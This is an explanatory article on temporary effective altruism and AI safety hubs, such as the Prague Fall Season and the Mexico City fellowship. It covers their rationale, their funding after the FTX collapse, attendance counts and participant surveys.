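# Temporary hubs in effective altruism and AI safety: the Prague Fall Season, the Mexico City fellowship and their successors

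## What a temporary hub is and how the 2022–2023 programmes came about

A temporary hub is a gathering that brings people from elsewhere to live and work in one city for a fixed period of weeks or months. From 2022 on, organisers in effective altruism and AI safety ran such gatherings in the Bahamas, Prague, Mexico City, Zanzibar and Da Nang, among other places. Participants usually brought their own work. They shared an office and often a house, and met for talks or dinner in the evening.

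Effective altruism is a movement of people who use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and then try to do it. The organisers of the *EA Summit* in Ho Chi Minh City in July 2026 listed global health and development, animal welfare and AI safety among the movement's main areas. AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, through work on law and policy and technical research on making systems do what people intend (alignment). Many AI safety researchers came to the field through effective altruism. Effective altruism and AI safety both overlap with the rationality community, which formed around the website LessWrong and studies how to reason well. The Prague programmes drew on that community as much as on effective altruism.

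People in effective altruism and AI safety cluster in a few expensive places, above all the San Francisco Bay Area, London and Oxford. *An EA's Guide to Berkeley and the Bay Area* (2022), by community members ES and Vaidehi, placed technical alignment groups such as Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and large grant-makers and the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco. About 140 people had access to Lightcone, one of Berkeley's two main shared offices, and about 40 worked there in any given week. A single room near the offices cost $1,600 to $1,800 a month, foreigners needed a visa to work, and the offices chose their members by criteria that ES and Vaidehi admitted were not always clear. Much of the appeal of gathering in Prague or Mexico City was avoiding these three obstacles.

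### Hubs, seasons and residencies

A hub in the ordinary sense is a city where many people in the same field live and work permanently, though the definition is loose. In 2022 the organisers in Prague called their city a second-tier hub because it had about 20 people in full-time jobs and about a hundred in the wider community. They said it was probably as large as any other hub in continental Europe. Someone in Berlin then counted more than 30 people with full-time jobs in that city.

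"Season" is the term used by Epistea, the Prague organisation behind the Prague Fall Season, for a temporary hub whose organisers schedule events, residents and visitors into the same few months so that they overlap. Jan Kulveit and a few collaborators founded Epistea in 2019 to do research and teaching on reasoning, according to its *Announcing a new organization*, and in 2022 Irena Kotíková and Kulveit turned it into an umbrella for a wider range of projects. A residency is a programme that houses or funds selected people, called residents (or fellows in Mexico City), for one to three months, while visitors come for days or a few weeks. A residency can be part of a season, as in Prague, or run on its own, as in Zanzibar.

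At a temporary hub, people do their ordinary work and run into each other again the next day, whereas at a weekend conference they have back-to-back meetings and fly out on Sunday. Epistea (2023) pointed out that something like a season already forms around the big conferences in London and San Francisco, when people stay on. These periods are short, though, and there is little infrastructure for those who stay. Kotíková's team had run such a conference in Prague and regretted that everyone left after the weekend.

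A permanent office has no end date, and most of its users live nearby. It can share a building with a temporary hub. Fixed Point, the house where the Prague Fall Season took place, stayed open through 2023 as an ordinary shared office with up to 50 desks and a guesthouse for ten.

The mentored research fellowship is the hardest of the three to tell apart. In *Apply Now*, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative offered housing, meals, an office and $8,000 for ten weeks, which looks much like a residency. But each fellow there works on a research project under a mentor, with one or two hours of supervision a week, while a typical resident in Mexico City kept a remote job. In 2023 Epistea combined features of both by asking for teams with projects, finding them mentors and expecting an output at the end. This affects the evidence on hubs, because if someone from a hybrid programme later gets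 a research job, the mentoring may have helped them more than living in the city did.

### Why being near each other might help

In economics, agglomeration benefits are the productivity gains people get from working near many others in their field. Gilles Duranton and Diego Puga sorted the causes into sharing, matching and learning in their 2004 survey *Micro-foundations of Urban Agglomeration Economies*.

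Sharing spreads fixed costs over many users, which is why a city can support an airport or a specialist supplier that no village could. Fixed Point is a small example. Epistea calculated the price of a desk, 880 euros a month, from the cost of running the house (*Announcing the Prague community space Fixed Point*, 2023). Fifty desks at that price bring in 44,000 euros a month. If only twenty-five are rented, the income halves but the building costs nearly the same.

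Matching means finding the right partner or job. In the standard model, workers' skills and employers' needs are points spread around a circle. When there are more employers, the average worker finds one whose needs are closer to their skills. The same reasoning applies to co-authors and co-founders. Each new person gives everyone else another possible partner, so ten people make 45 possible pairs and twenty-five make 300, although most pairs will never have a reason to work together.

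Learning covers both new ideas and know-how that passes between people who see each other often. *What's the theory of change of "Come to the bay over the summer!"?* (2022) describes a newcomer's experience of Berkeley. The writer had been planning a career in alignment research but learned only in person how far the main groups disagreed about basic premises. The writer guessed that talking elsewhere to people who had been to the Bay would probably give less than half the benefit. In an update a year later, the writer was less enthusiastic, saying that the gains had depended on access to a particular office and on an outgoing personality, and that perhaps as many people disliked the place as liked it. This is one person's account, and the update is at least as informative as the original post.

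An end date affects each mechanism differently. People benefit from a shared office only while they use it, but a good match or a lesson can still help them after they leave, provided a few weeks were enough to gain it. Duranton and Puga were writing about people who live in a city for years, so their theory gives no figure for how long matching or learning takes.

### The programmes in order

- January 2022, the Bahamas. In *FTX EA Fellowships* (2021), published on 25 October 2021, the FTX Foundation offered travel, up to six months' housing, a shared office and $10,000 to people who could do effective altruist work from there. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had its headquarters in the Bahamas, paid.
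- Summer 2022, the Bay Area. No single organiser or funder stood behind this one. Several programmes, including the alignment training scheme SERI MATS, happened to bring people to Berkeley at once, and local people invited others to come along.
- September to December 2022, Prague. Epistea hosted 25 long-term residents and, by its own count, over 300 international visitors. It did not name the pilot's funder when it reported those figures.
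- 1 November 2022 to 30 January 2023, Mexico City. The FTX Future Fund paid for a programme that cost about $333,000, according to the organisers' review, *Reflecting on the EA Mexico Residency Fellowship*.
- January to March 2023, Zanzibar. Daniel Yu, who ran the African technology company Wasoko, co-founded and funded a residency for people working on African problems. A newsletter writer who interviewed its facilitator gave the number of residents as 18; one of the residents put it at about 15.
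- 4 to 18 May, almost certainly 2023, Dubai. Rahul Swaminathan, who lived there, organised the two-week *Dubai EA Fellowship* and paid for all of it. His advisers had attended the Bahamas, Prague and Mexico City programmes.
- 1 September to 10 December 2023, Prague again. Epistea (2023) expected 30 residents. The Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian group that teaches reasoning skills, had made a preliminary commitment to fund part of the residency, as Epistea noted in *New wind in rationality's sails*.
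- January and February 2024, Mexico City. The ITAM AI Futures Fellowship, at the Instituto Tecnológico Autónomo de México, ran for eight weeks with mentors. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended $390,155 for the programme.
- February to July 2026, Da Nang, Vietnam. A group of friends organised the Da Nang Impact Hub in their own time, with no funder.

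The ITAM programme only partly fits this list. Its staff described it as a university programme on AI that did not aim to build an effective altruism community in Mexico. It was a temporary hub because of the outside researchers invited to work around the fellows. In *Visit Mexico City in January and February*, the organisers offered these researchers desks and weekday lunches for up to two months, but by default no travel or housing.

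The Da Nang Impact Hub first advertised a two-month run, from 1 February to 1 April 2026. One of its participants announced an extension to July in *Why more EAs should move to Vietnam*, and the second stretch was listed as *EA Coliving Hub in Da Nang (Apr–Jul 2026)*. Da Nang had drawn 25 participants in total by the time the same group planned its next three hubs. Nobody paid a fee or received a salary. EA Impact Hubs' *Join the next Impact Hubs* (2026) gives the dates for the new hubs: Sofia from 13 July to 27 August, Porto from 28 August to 10 October, and Chiang Mai from 11 October to at least 11 December.

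Unlike most of its successors, the Bahamas fellowship was meant to create a lasting community. FTX planned to accept 10 to 25 people in the first round, and one of the fellowship's two stated aims was to start an effective altruism community on the islands. Replies in the thread *Can you say more about the motivation behind building an EA community* raised objections that later programmes would also face. One commenter called a fellowship in a crypto-friendly tax haven tone-deaf for a movement that preached moral rigour. Another warned of a "town/gown" split in which newcomers and Bahamians hardly met, and suggested inviting local students and young professionals from the start.

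### What the collapse of FTX changed

The money for Mexico City came through the regranting programme of the Future Fund, the FTX Foundation's grant-maker for projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The programme gave independent part-time grant-makers their own budgets, typically from $250,000 to a few million dollars, to spend within about six months (Future Fund, 2022). The fund invited 21 people to take part, hoping they would spot projects that a large funder would miss. The Mexico City fellowship was such a project, offering a shared house and office for three months in a city with few effective altruists.

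FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 amid evidence that it had misused its customers' money, and the Future Fund ended with it. The Mexico City programme was then ten days old, and the Prague season was in its third month.

Both programmes continued, and the Mexico City organisers had already received their grant, but they lost the public-facing half of their plan. Fellows had agreed to spend four to eight hours a month on community building, such as university talks and camps for students. Effective altruism groups in much of the world then suspended public outreach because of the scandal. One of the organisers, replying to a critic of the review, gave this as the reason for cancelling every community activity planned in the city. The organisers put on more events for the fellows instead. The fellowship was therefore never a proper test of whether visiting professionals can build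 up a local group, and its thin local result is not fair evidence against the idea or support for it.

Prague's season mostly gathered people who already belonged to the movement, so it had less outreach to lose. The change there was in the following year's budget. In 2022 Epistea had offered residents a stipend and reimbursed their travel and housing. In 2023 it asked participants to help pay for the house, and it was still looking for money for stipends and staff when it announced the season. It also told short-term visitors that it had no discretionary funds to support them (Epistea, 2023). Epistea did not publicly blame FTX, but the timing fits the loss of a major funder of such projects. Zanzibar had Yu's funding and went ahead as planned. Anne Nganga, who ran it, expected a little more scrutiny but made no changes.

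### Four views of the same gatherings

Organisers and critics of these programmes disagree about what a temporary hub is for. Epistea argues that concentrating people and events in a few months creates collaborations that would otherwise not start, and lets people live where they like for the rest of the year. The Mexico City and Zanzibar organisers cared more about the region, and wanted visitors from abroad to connect isolated local people to the wider movement and encourage them to go further. Sceptics answer that the same money would do more if spent on salaries for local organisers, a permanent office, or plane tickets to existing hubs. Much of this objection does not apply to the volunteer-run gathering in Da Nang, which uses little or no grant money because participants cover their own living costs.

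They differ on three questions of fact: how much of a permanent hub's benefit a person can get in a few weeks, whether the collaborations lasted once people had gone home, and whether the host communities grew. The case for hosting visitors in Mexico City or Zanzibar depends heavily on that growth, while Epistea's can hold without it, since a season may be worth holding even if Prague itself gains nobody.

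## The case for a season: the Prague Fall Season

Epistea's case for a season is that it brings visitors to a city at the same time. Someone who would gain from a few weeks in Berkeley or Prague can usually go in any month, so visitors go in different months and miss each other. Suppose thirty people each want to spend ten weeks in a city. If they spread their visits evenly over a year, about six of them are there in any given week. If they all come within the same twelve weeks, the average is 25, with nobody staying any longer. An end date encourages people to overlap, because anyone who puts the trip off until spring will find the others gone. On the website for the first season, Prague Fall Season (2022), the organisers gave this density of people as the main benefit of having a season.

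People still need to know which weeks to choose. The organisers wrote that the autumn's events would give them a Schelling point, a term named after the economist Thomas Schelling. He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two could not talk beforehand. Many chose Grand Central Station at noon. Other places would have worked, but each person picked the one they expected the other to pick. Would-be visitors to Prague had the same problem, since they lived in several countries and mostly did not know each other's plans. They could plan their visits around a workshop and assume that others would do the same.

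A big conference also gathers many people on known dates, but only for a few days, and nobody tells them they would gain by staying longer. A weekend is long enough for two strangers to find out that they work on similar problems, but they go home before they have time to try working together.

People have to move to a permanent hub to get the same density of colleagues. Under Epistea's scheme, they could spend two or three months among colleagues and the rest of the year wherever they liked. The organisers hoped other cities would hold seasons at other times, which would let people plan their year around a known calendar, and suggested a couple of months in the Bay Area, possibly in winter. They also expected the core members of the community, who travel a great deal, to have less flying and jet lag. That is plausible for someone who replaces several short trips with one long stay. A season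 doesn't reduce travel for someone who flies in for a four-day workshop, and short-term visitors far outnumbered residents in 2022.

The organisers credited Elizabeth Garrett with the original idea, which she meant for a person's own life as well as for the community. Irena Kotíková, who led the project, explained it in a talk at EAGxBerlin 2023, a regional effective altruism conference. *A New Model for Global Community Building*, a third party's notes on the talk, is the most detailed account of the first season. According to the notes, Kotíková described spending one stretch of life mainly on a career, another on health and another on friends, because nobody can do everything well at the same time. She applied the same thinking to communities, which usually run their activities at a steady pace all year.

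In the discussion of the 2022 plan, one defender also argued that a single giant hub makes the whole movement fragile. If effective altruism became a target in America's culture wars, for example, a movement centred there would suffer from both the hostility and its members' reaction to it. The same person said that Prague had had a shared office since about 2017 but had neglected to advertise itself, so the season would make an existing community better known. Another reader worried that funded hubs would bid against each other for the same people.

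The organisers chose Prague partly because it was walkable and cheap, so people could live longer on their savings while they tried something new. They also described it as calmer than the Bay Area, where competition for attention distracts some people from their work, though they admitted that anyone who felt too settled and unambitious would do better in California. EU citizens can work freely in the Czech Republic. The organisers said that citizens of many other countries could come for three months without a visa, and that people from eastern Europe and Asia often found a Czech visa easier to get than a British or American one. They also mentioned that Einstein worked on general relativity in Prague, though he stayed for sixteen months, much longer than a season.

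### The first season, autumn 2022

Most of Epistea's season team had just run EAGxPrague, a conference on 13–15 May 2022. They decided that same month to hold a season in September. Kotíková gave several reasons in her talk. Visitors to the conference had liked Prague, and the team wanted an alternative to Oxford and the Bay Area that mainland Europeans could reach more easily. Will MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the movement's founders, had been encouraging people to think big. Money also seemed to be available, including from the FTX Foundation, though it is unclear from the notes whether FTX paid for the season.

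The core of the season was a residency of up to three months, from September to November. Besides the stipend and expenses, residents got a desk, introductions to local organisations, a retreat near Prague and coaching from a programme run by Tee Barnett. Prague Fall Season invited both people with a remote project who wanted a change of scene and people looking to start something new or make a big decision. The residents Epistea chose worked on animal welfare, AI safety, forecasting, pandemic preparedness, community building, operations and communications, and some were still exploring when they arrived rather than bringing a project.

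One prospective resident, who led a small group far from any hub, wanted to spend some time in Prague among people with the same concerns and then go home. Epistea's argument works best in this case, since a permanent hub would have been of little use to someone with a group to run elsewhere.

Everyone met at Fixed Point, a villa in the Vinohrady district that Epistea fitted out for the season. The local community had used a room in a teahouse since 2016, and its organisers credited much of their success to having a place to meet, but by 2022 they had outgrown it. According to Epistea's *Announcing the Prague community space* (2023), the new house had five floors, two large kitchens, a small gym, a nap room and a common room for 60. The offices had desks for one to eight people, and Kotíková estimated that 70 to 80 people could work in the house if some used the sofas. Visitors could stay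 in its guest house next door for up to three weeks. A participant from 2022 later wrote that it was by far the best office they had been to. They had worked as a travelling researcher since the season, a life close to the one Epistea describes in its argument.

The season's team tracked more than 70 events, from small discussion groups to a retreat for community builders from eastern Europe. AI Safety Camp, a programme in which teams try out research on AI risk, also met there. The largest draw was a series of four workshops by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). Each was a four-and-a-half-day retreat in a village about 90 minutes from Prague, where instructors taught techniques for making decisions and examining one's own thinking. CFAR had held none for nearly three years because of the pandemic. The workshops were free, and CFAR warned applicants that the material was experimental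 and suggested they come early or stay late to join the season. Three fell between 20 October and 21 November, inside Epistea's season, though the last of the dates was still provisional when applications opened.

The workshops drew 137 participants and 19 staff and instructors. Kingsley (2025), in *2022 Czech Workshops*, CFAR's own account of its history, called them successful and said that they had kept CFAR's public teaching alive. The season only partly explains this attendance, because CFAR had already taught one or two workshops in Czechia every year from 2017 to 2020. Still, four in one autumn was many more than usual, and the shared timing gave participants a reason to stay on that they would not have had in earlier years. It is not known how many did.

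### How many people came

The organisers aimed to add an average of 30 to 60 longer-stay people to the city, along with a few hundred who would come for an event and stay some days around it. Epistea (2023) reported 25 long-term residents and over 300 international visitors. In a post about the house published the same day, it put the number of visitors at 350. Kotíková later gave different figures in a talk in Berlin, but the notes on that talk are someone else's summary and may contain errors.

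| | Plan for 2022 | Epistea, May 2023 | *A New Model for Global Community Building* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer stays | 30–60 people on average | 25 residents | 27 residents, about 9.2 weeks each |
| Visitors | a few hundred | over 300 from abroad | about 150 tracked |
| Events | no target | no count | over 70 |
| Most people in the house at once | space for up to 50 | no count | about 55–60 |

A couple of people joining late or leaving early could explain the difference between 25 and 27 residents. The visitor numbers are harder to reconcile. Kotíková also said that about 357 people had joined the season's Slack workspace. Subtracting the residents leaves about 330, which would fit "over 300", although some of those people must have been Czech. Alternatively, if the 150 tracked visitors did not include the people at the CFAR workshops, adding the 137 participants and 19 staff gives 306.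 Epistea did not explain in either post how it had counted. If the second explanation is right, about half of the season's visitors came for a retreat in a village and may have spent little time in the house.

Time spent is a better guide to density than the number of arrivals. Twenty-seven residents stayed 9.2 weeks each, or about 248 weeks in total. The 137 workshop participants attended for four and a half days each, or about 88 weeks in total, mostly outside the city. So the residents, who were fewer than one in ten of the people on Slack, probably accounted for a large share of the time that visitors from abroad spent at Fixed Point.

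The residents alone were too few to meet the target. Their 248 weeks, spread over a twelve-week season, average about 21 residents in town at any one time. Reaching the organisers' lower figure of 30 would have taken nine or ten more people on long visits every week, and Kotíková's figures do not separate long visits from short ones. The peak of 55 to 60 people in the house does not show whether the season met the target either, since it probably included Epistea's staff and local people with desks. The number of people in the house rose through the early weeks and fell again towards December, so a resident who came for only the first or last month would have met fewer people. The season filled its building, with more people than desks at the peak, but the number of people on longer stays seems to have been near the bottom of the organisers' range or below it.

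That was still a big change for a city with about 20 full-time workers in the field, because 21 extra people in an average week would have doubled their number.

### What the organisers learned

The team knew that four months was very little time to prepare such a programme. Kotíková said they deliberately chose to start with an imperfect version rather than wait another year and a half for a polished one. Outsiders could see the haste. Prague Fall Season advertised the residency with a desk in an office but said the details would follow, and CFAR could tell its applicants only that more information about the season was coming.

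The team was also launching the new form of Epistea, the house and the programme all at once, and whenever it attended to two of them, the third suffered. Kotíková was organising the CFAR workshops with John Steidley as well. She told her Berlin audience that the dull parts of the work had required more than the team expected. A season that repays travel and housing for dozens of people needs working procedures for invoices, reimbursements and record-keeping before anyone arrives, and the Prague season did not have all of them in place.

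Residents told the organisers that they had wanted more guidance and a clearer idea of what Epistea expected of them. This was probably partly because Epistea had invited and accepted both people with remote jobs and people who came to make a big decision, and had given them much the same programme. People with remote jobs need a desk and good company, while people making a big decision may need someone to help them make it.

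Kotíková also advised organisers to write down their rules, from the cleaning rota to what happens when somebody complains about another participant's behaviour. A local group that meets all year grows slowly, and newcomers pick up its habits from older members, but most people in a season arrive from different countries within weeks of each other and have no shared habits to pick up. Kotíková said Epistea was not fully prepared for serious trouble and was lucky to avoid it.

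Keeping the place intellectually lively was a central aim, but Kotíková found it hard to do consistently with a varied group that changed from week to week. Bringing many people together evidently did not produce good conversation unaided, and staff had to keep arranging it. Organisers spent their days attending to other people's needs and moods, which is exhausting, and Kotíková urged them to plan breaks, time alone and a clear division of duties. A permanent hub spreads this work over many people and years. In a season, a small team does most of it in three months, which is hard on the organisers even though the concentration helps participants.

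She was advising other community builders on how to run a season better. She told them to form hypotheses and ask for feedback, but above all to act without waiting for certainty. Whether the residents achieved more in Prague than they would have at home is a separate question that depends on what became of their projects and collaborations.

### The second season and its residency

For 2023 the organisers limited the season mainly to three subjects: existential security (the prevention of catastrophes that could end humanity or ruin its future), rationality, and epistemics (how people form beliefs and could do so better). The residency took only projects on rationality and epistemics. Epistea argued that work on new methods of clear thinking had slowed, and that few people still did it, because the LessWrong community had turned its attention to AI risk. It considered this work relevant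 to AI risk, since many of the dangers in the arrival of powerful AI would depend on whether people, and especially groups, could think clearly about it.

Narrowing the subject also made it more likely that any two residents would have something to work on together. Among 27 people there are 351 possible pairs, but if they were spread evenly over the seven fields that Kotíková mentioned, only about 40 of those pairs would share a field. The first season was partly meant to produce conversations between fields, but someone looking for a co-author on a forecasting paper would have had perhaps three candidates.

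The bigger change was that people applied in teams, each with a mentor and an output to deliver. In May 2023 Epistea asked for six to ten teams of three to five members to work at Fixed Point from 18 September to 25 November. By July it was planning for 20 to 30 people. Each member had to give the project at least 20 hours a week, which left room for a part-time job. Anna Salamon, Jan Kulveit and five others were provisionally listed as mentors.

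The suggested projects included developing new methods for groups to coordinate without relying on shared false beliefs, finding simple explanations to help the public think about AI, writing textbooks, and designing workshops. Another was building an AI tool to help with "double crux", a CFAR technique in which two people who disagree look for a question whose answer would change both their minds.

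These changes answered the residents' main complaint, since a team with a mentor and a deadline knows what it is there to do. In 2022 the promise was that people would meet in Prague and start something together, whereas a team that applied together in 2023 had already found its collaborators. Epistea offered to match people who applied alone, and it wanted the teams to exchange ideas, but much of the pairing-up now happened on application forms in July. Good work from the 2023 teams would therefore be weaker evidence for the value of chance meetings than a collaboration that began over lunch in 2022.

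Readers of Epistea's call on LessWrong disagreed about how to recognise good work. One feared that people training in rationality would persuade themselves they had improved, and wanted participants to finish with a concrete result that others could reproduce. Another replied that useful methods tend to raise a person's rate of improvement in ways that are hard to measure, so two months is too short to see much. A third agreed that self-deception was a real risk, but said many of the improvements in their own life could not be traced to any single cause. For funders, the first reader's argument is stronger, because a programme whose benefits take years to appear needs some earlier sign of them, and nobody in the exchange proposed one.

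The rest of the redesign was due to a lack of money. Epistea had four full-time staff and four contractors in 2023 but no institutional funder, and it relied on project grants and the fees it charged other projects for administration. It could no longer promise to pay residents, though teams could apply to CFAR separately for some support. Epistea encouraged people who could not come without funding to apply anyway, and hoped to know more by late July, less than two months before the start. These terms were less generous than those in 2022 and probably favoured people with savings or a flexible employer.

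Visitors faced a vaguer offer too. Epistea set no limit on short stays other than the end of the season, by then 15 December. Two readers asked in the comments for a calendar of events, and neither got an answer there. Dates had made the first season a Schelling point, and in 2022 the website had listed the CFAR workshops and other events. Without such dates, a visitor choosing a week in October 2023 had little reason to think others would choose the same one.

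The CFAR workshops, the main attraction of the first year, were also missing. According to Kingsley, as of September 2025 CFAR had taught no mainline workshop in Czechia since the 2022 series. The house still hosted some events in 2023. Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten met there that autumn, as announced in *Prague, Czech Republic ACX Meetups Everywhere Fall 2023* (2023). Fellows from PIBBSS, a research programme that brings ideas from biology and social science to AI risk, spent the second half of their summer there and left in mid-September, according to PIBBSS's *Retrospective*. They overlapped with the season for about two weeks and would have left before the Epistea residents began on the 18th.

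Epistea seems to have run no season after 2023, when its public announcements of them stop. So the last step of the argument, in which cities take turns and people plan their year around them, was never really tested in Prague. A real test would have needed several cities and enough repetition for people to trust the dates. The nearest thing since is the Da Nang organisers' series of three further hubs in 2026, but one group runs them all, and nobody has to coordinate one city's calendar with another's.

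## The case for hosting visitors to build up a young community: Mexico City and Zanzibar

Epistea's case for a season depends on what visitors gain from one another. Sandra Malagón and her team in Mexico City also had in mind Latin Americans living in the region who had taken up the ideas of effective altruism but had hardly anyone nearby to work with. The team hoped that experienced visitors would help these people by living and working near them for a few weeks.

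Malagón knew these people from her job. She and Laura González had coordinated the Spanish-speaking community since the summer of 2021, when they got a grant to do it professionally. According to *The Spanish-Speaking Effective Altruism community is awesome* (Sevilla, 2022), earlier efforts in Spain, Argentina and elsewhere had languished because nobody was dedicated to them. Sevilla, who called his own post biased, credited the two with running about 40 rounds of an online introductory course for about 150 people, and camps in Mexico and Colombia for about 80. Roughly ten of the campers became highly engaged.

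Courses and camps bring in beginners, but somebody in Bogotá who has finished the course and wants to work on pandemic preparedness needs to meet people who already do, and most of them are in other countries. Malagón and González also led the team behind Latin America's first effective altruism conference. The team's *Save the date EAGx LatAm* (2022) lists visa problems and awkward, expensive flights among the obstacles to attending events in the United States or Europe. A later notice, *Applications for EAGx LatAm closing on the 20th of December*, argues that visas, mother tongue and family background, rather than talent, make it easier for some people to hear about the movement and to be heard in it. It argues that the movement loses by this too, because people elsewhere could point out its blind spots.

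So Malagón's team proposed bringing experienced people to Mexico City instead. A Colombian student needs a visa to visit Berkeley and may not get one, but Malagón (2022), in *Mexico EA Fellowship*, expected people from the United States, Europe, Britain and most of Latin America to be able to enter Mexico and work remotely without one. Food and transport there were also cheap. In their review of the programme, the organisers added that local people who see how committed the visitors are may take on more ambitious work themselves.

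Epistea's argument doesn't depend on local contact, but in Mexico City the visitors had to meet local people often enough and for long enough to matter. Even in the plan there were several obstacles to this, including language. Malagón warned applicants that only about 10% of Mexicans speak English. A member of the Spanish-speaking community replied that at least 80% of its members were comfortable in English, and another reader suggested holding some sessions in Spanish for the rest, who might speak up more readily in their own language. The 80% figure probably understates the language barrier, since people without good English seldom get far into a movement that mostly reads and talks in English. More talks in Spanish was one of the most common requests at the January 2023 conference, as Ikta, Aristizábal and colleagues (2023) reported in *What Has EAGxLatAm 2023 Taught Us*.

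Another obstacle was the wish to keep visitors safe and comfortable. Malagón responded to worries about crime by citing homicide rates for three central boroughs, which ranged from 4.1 to 16.6 per 100,000 residents, compared with 20.7 in Chicago. One reader thought homicides alone were too narrow a measure. Another replied that figures for the whole city would not help much either, because the fellows would spend most of their time in its safest parts. But the safest parts of a large Latin American city are often the richest, and local students are less likely to live there. A reader with Peruvian parents made this point a few weeks before the programme began and urged the fellows to live among working-class or middle-class Mexicans.

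### The plan for Mexico City and what came of it

Malagón planned to host about 35 people at a time from November to January. About 20 would be fellows staying throughout, and the other 15 places would rotate among visitors staying two to four weeks. Everyone would get a private room with a bathroom, a desk, and breakfast and lunch on weekdays, and some would get help with travel. People already living in the city could apply for just a desk. The team wanted a mix of experienced professionals from abroad and promising Spanish speakers.

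In return, each fellow would do four to eight hours of community work a month, which could include mentoring the younger fellows. Twenty fellows would have given between 240 and 480 hours over the three months, or six to twelve weeks of work for one full-time organiser. That is not much from twenty people, so the plan made sense only if the visitors could offer something a local organiser could not, such as first-hand knowledge of a field or an introduction to an employer.

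The conference took place in Mexico City on 6–8 January, near the end of the programme. The organisers invited all the fellows automatically and let December visitors stay until the 10th to attend. The conference gave people a reason to choose the same weeks, much as the CFAR workshops had in Prague that autumn. It was also the only time when several dozen Latin American newcomers were certain to be in the same building as the visitors.

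102 people from 25 countries took part, only 11 of them as fellows and the other 91 as visitors. The organisers did not explain in their review why they had so few fellows, but the timetable was probably part of the reason. Malagón announced the programme on 30 August and promised the last applicants an answer by 24 September, which left them a little over five weeks to arrange three months away from home. A visit of two or three weeks is much easier to fit in.

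The organisers put the average stay at about four weeks. If that covers all 102 participants, they spent some 400 weeks in the city in total, and about 31 were there at any one time, still close to the planned 35. Fellows were meant to hold more than half of the places, but eleven fellows staying for the full thirteen weeks account for only about a third of the total time. Visitors, at roughly three weeks each, account for the rest. A local member who got to know someone at the office in November would usually have found that person gone by Christmas.

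It is less clear how many of the participants were Latin American. In their review, the organisers reported that 32% of fellows came from the region, but there were 11 fellows, so three would be 27% and four would be 36%. The figure probably describes all 102 participants, since 33 of them would be 32%. In that case about two-thirds came from outside Latin America, and the review does not give the number of Mexicans among the rest.

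The community work never took place, because the movement halted its public outreach after the FTX collapse. The cancelled talks and camps would have introduced fellows to students who had never heard of the programme. Fellows and visitors could still meet local people who came to the office or the conference, or whom they sought out themselves, but these were mainly people already in the community. The organisers wrote that the cancellations had also kept them from including more local participants, and listed this as something to improve next time.

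Some of the loss had nothing to do with FTX, because having 11 fellows instead of 20 would have cut the promised hours by almost half anyway, to between 130 and 260. One participant, who declared a close personal tie to Malagón, thought the team had run the programme competently and with great attention to detail, but recalled that living in an effective altruist house during those months of scandal was not fun.

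### What the participants thought

About forty participants, roughly 39% of the total, answered the organisers' survey. One chart shows 41 responses, but the percentages the organisers reported are all multiples of 2.5%, as they would be with forty. The organisers did not report fellows and visitors separately, so the opinion of someone who came for two weeks counts as much as that of someone who stayed for three months.

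Respondents rated how likely they were to recommend the fellowship to a friend or colleague with similar interests, giving an average of 8.48 out of 10. Seventeen gave a 10, and five gave less than 7. The organisers also asked how satisfied respondents were with seven aspects of the programme.

| Aspect | Satisfied | What participants told the organisers |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of Mexico City | 95% | liked the climate, food and culture; some disliked the pollution and crowds |
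| Choice of fellows and visitors | 87.5% | a diverse and talented group |
| Support from the organisers | 80% | responsive, though some wanted more proactive contact |
| Office | 77.5% | well equipped; some wanted a warmer, more creative place |
| Activities | 70% | wanted more professional and social events |
| Shared house | 65% | noise at night, unreliable internet, building security |
| Food | 57.5% | wanted more variety and better quality |

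Participants were happiest with the city and the company, and least happy with the house and the meals, which were the two largest items in the budget. The organisers said the noise was worse than they expected. A man staying at the house in September 2022 had commented under the announcement, five weeks before the fellows moved in, that some rooms had trouble with a nearby bar or club. The score for activities fits what happened to the programme, since the organisers had to replace a calendar of local events with whatever they and a few volunteers could put on.

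The best available comparison for the fellowship's score of 8.48 is the January conference, which several of the same people organised in the same city and which asked the same question. Ikta and colleagues reported an average of 9.08 from 69 of the 223 attendees. Only 3% of those respondents gave less than 7, compared with 12.5% for the fellowship. The higher score does not mean the conference was more useful, because people tolerate problems over a weekend, such as a nightclub next door, that they would not tolerate over a month.

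The organisers also reported 714 new connections. Their review does not define a connection or explain the count, but 714 is exactly seven times 102, so they probably applied a survey average to everybody. In their conference report, Ikta and colleagues defined a connection as "a person you feel comfortable reaching out to" and gave an average of 9.68 per participant. For 223 people that comes to nearly 2,160, but they reported half as many, 1,079, so they must have halved the total because each connection joins two people. If they did the same for the fellowship, its participants made about fourteen new connections each, somewhat more than at the conference. If they did not, participants made seven each, fewer than at the three-day conference.

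Neither figure is impressive for a stay of about a month, but the organisers did not base their case on the number. They wrote that most of the connections were close ones, between people who had spent many days together rather than half an hour. That is plausible, and forming such connections is the main reason to hold a residency instead of another conference. The number of connections is also a poor measure of what the fellowship did, because it counts a co-founder and a casual acquaintance equally.

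In the same survey, 30% of respondents (12 people) valued the fellowship at more than $10,000, and 40% (16 people) said they would consider moving to Mexico City if it had an established hub. Sixteen newcomers would be a lot for a young community, nearly as many as the Prague community's full-time workforce in 2022. But they said only that they would consider moving, and only if a hub already existed. Somebody would have to move first, and the organisers did not ask who would.

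### A participant's objection and Malagón's reply

The organisers wrote in the review's quick facts that 42.5% of participants had rated the fellowship 10 out of 10. One participant objected in the comments that this was misleading, because the survey question had been about recommending the programme. The participant had given a high mark because any friend would love a free month in Mexico City with the flight paid, but would have given a lower one for satisfaction. Malagón thanked the participant and said she would check whether the problem lay in translation or interpretation.

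The participant was right about the wording, and the review supports the broader point. Satisfaction averaged 76% across the seven items, well below what a reader would infer from all those tens. The $10,000 valuations are open to the same doubt. Three months' rent, a desk and weekday meals in London could account for most of that sum for a fellow who would otherwise have paid for them, even one who met nobody useful. The organisers would have learned more by asking how much people would have paid to come if they had to cover their own living costs.

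The participant also complained that the house and the office were both in one of the most expensive districts of the city, which made the programme needlessly costly. About half of the catered office meals contained meat, although the movement's conferences serve only plant-based food, and many participants had not heard why. Malagón replied that some people had asked for other options, that the team did not want to impose a diet on anyone, and that there was always a vegan choice.

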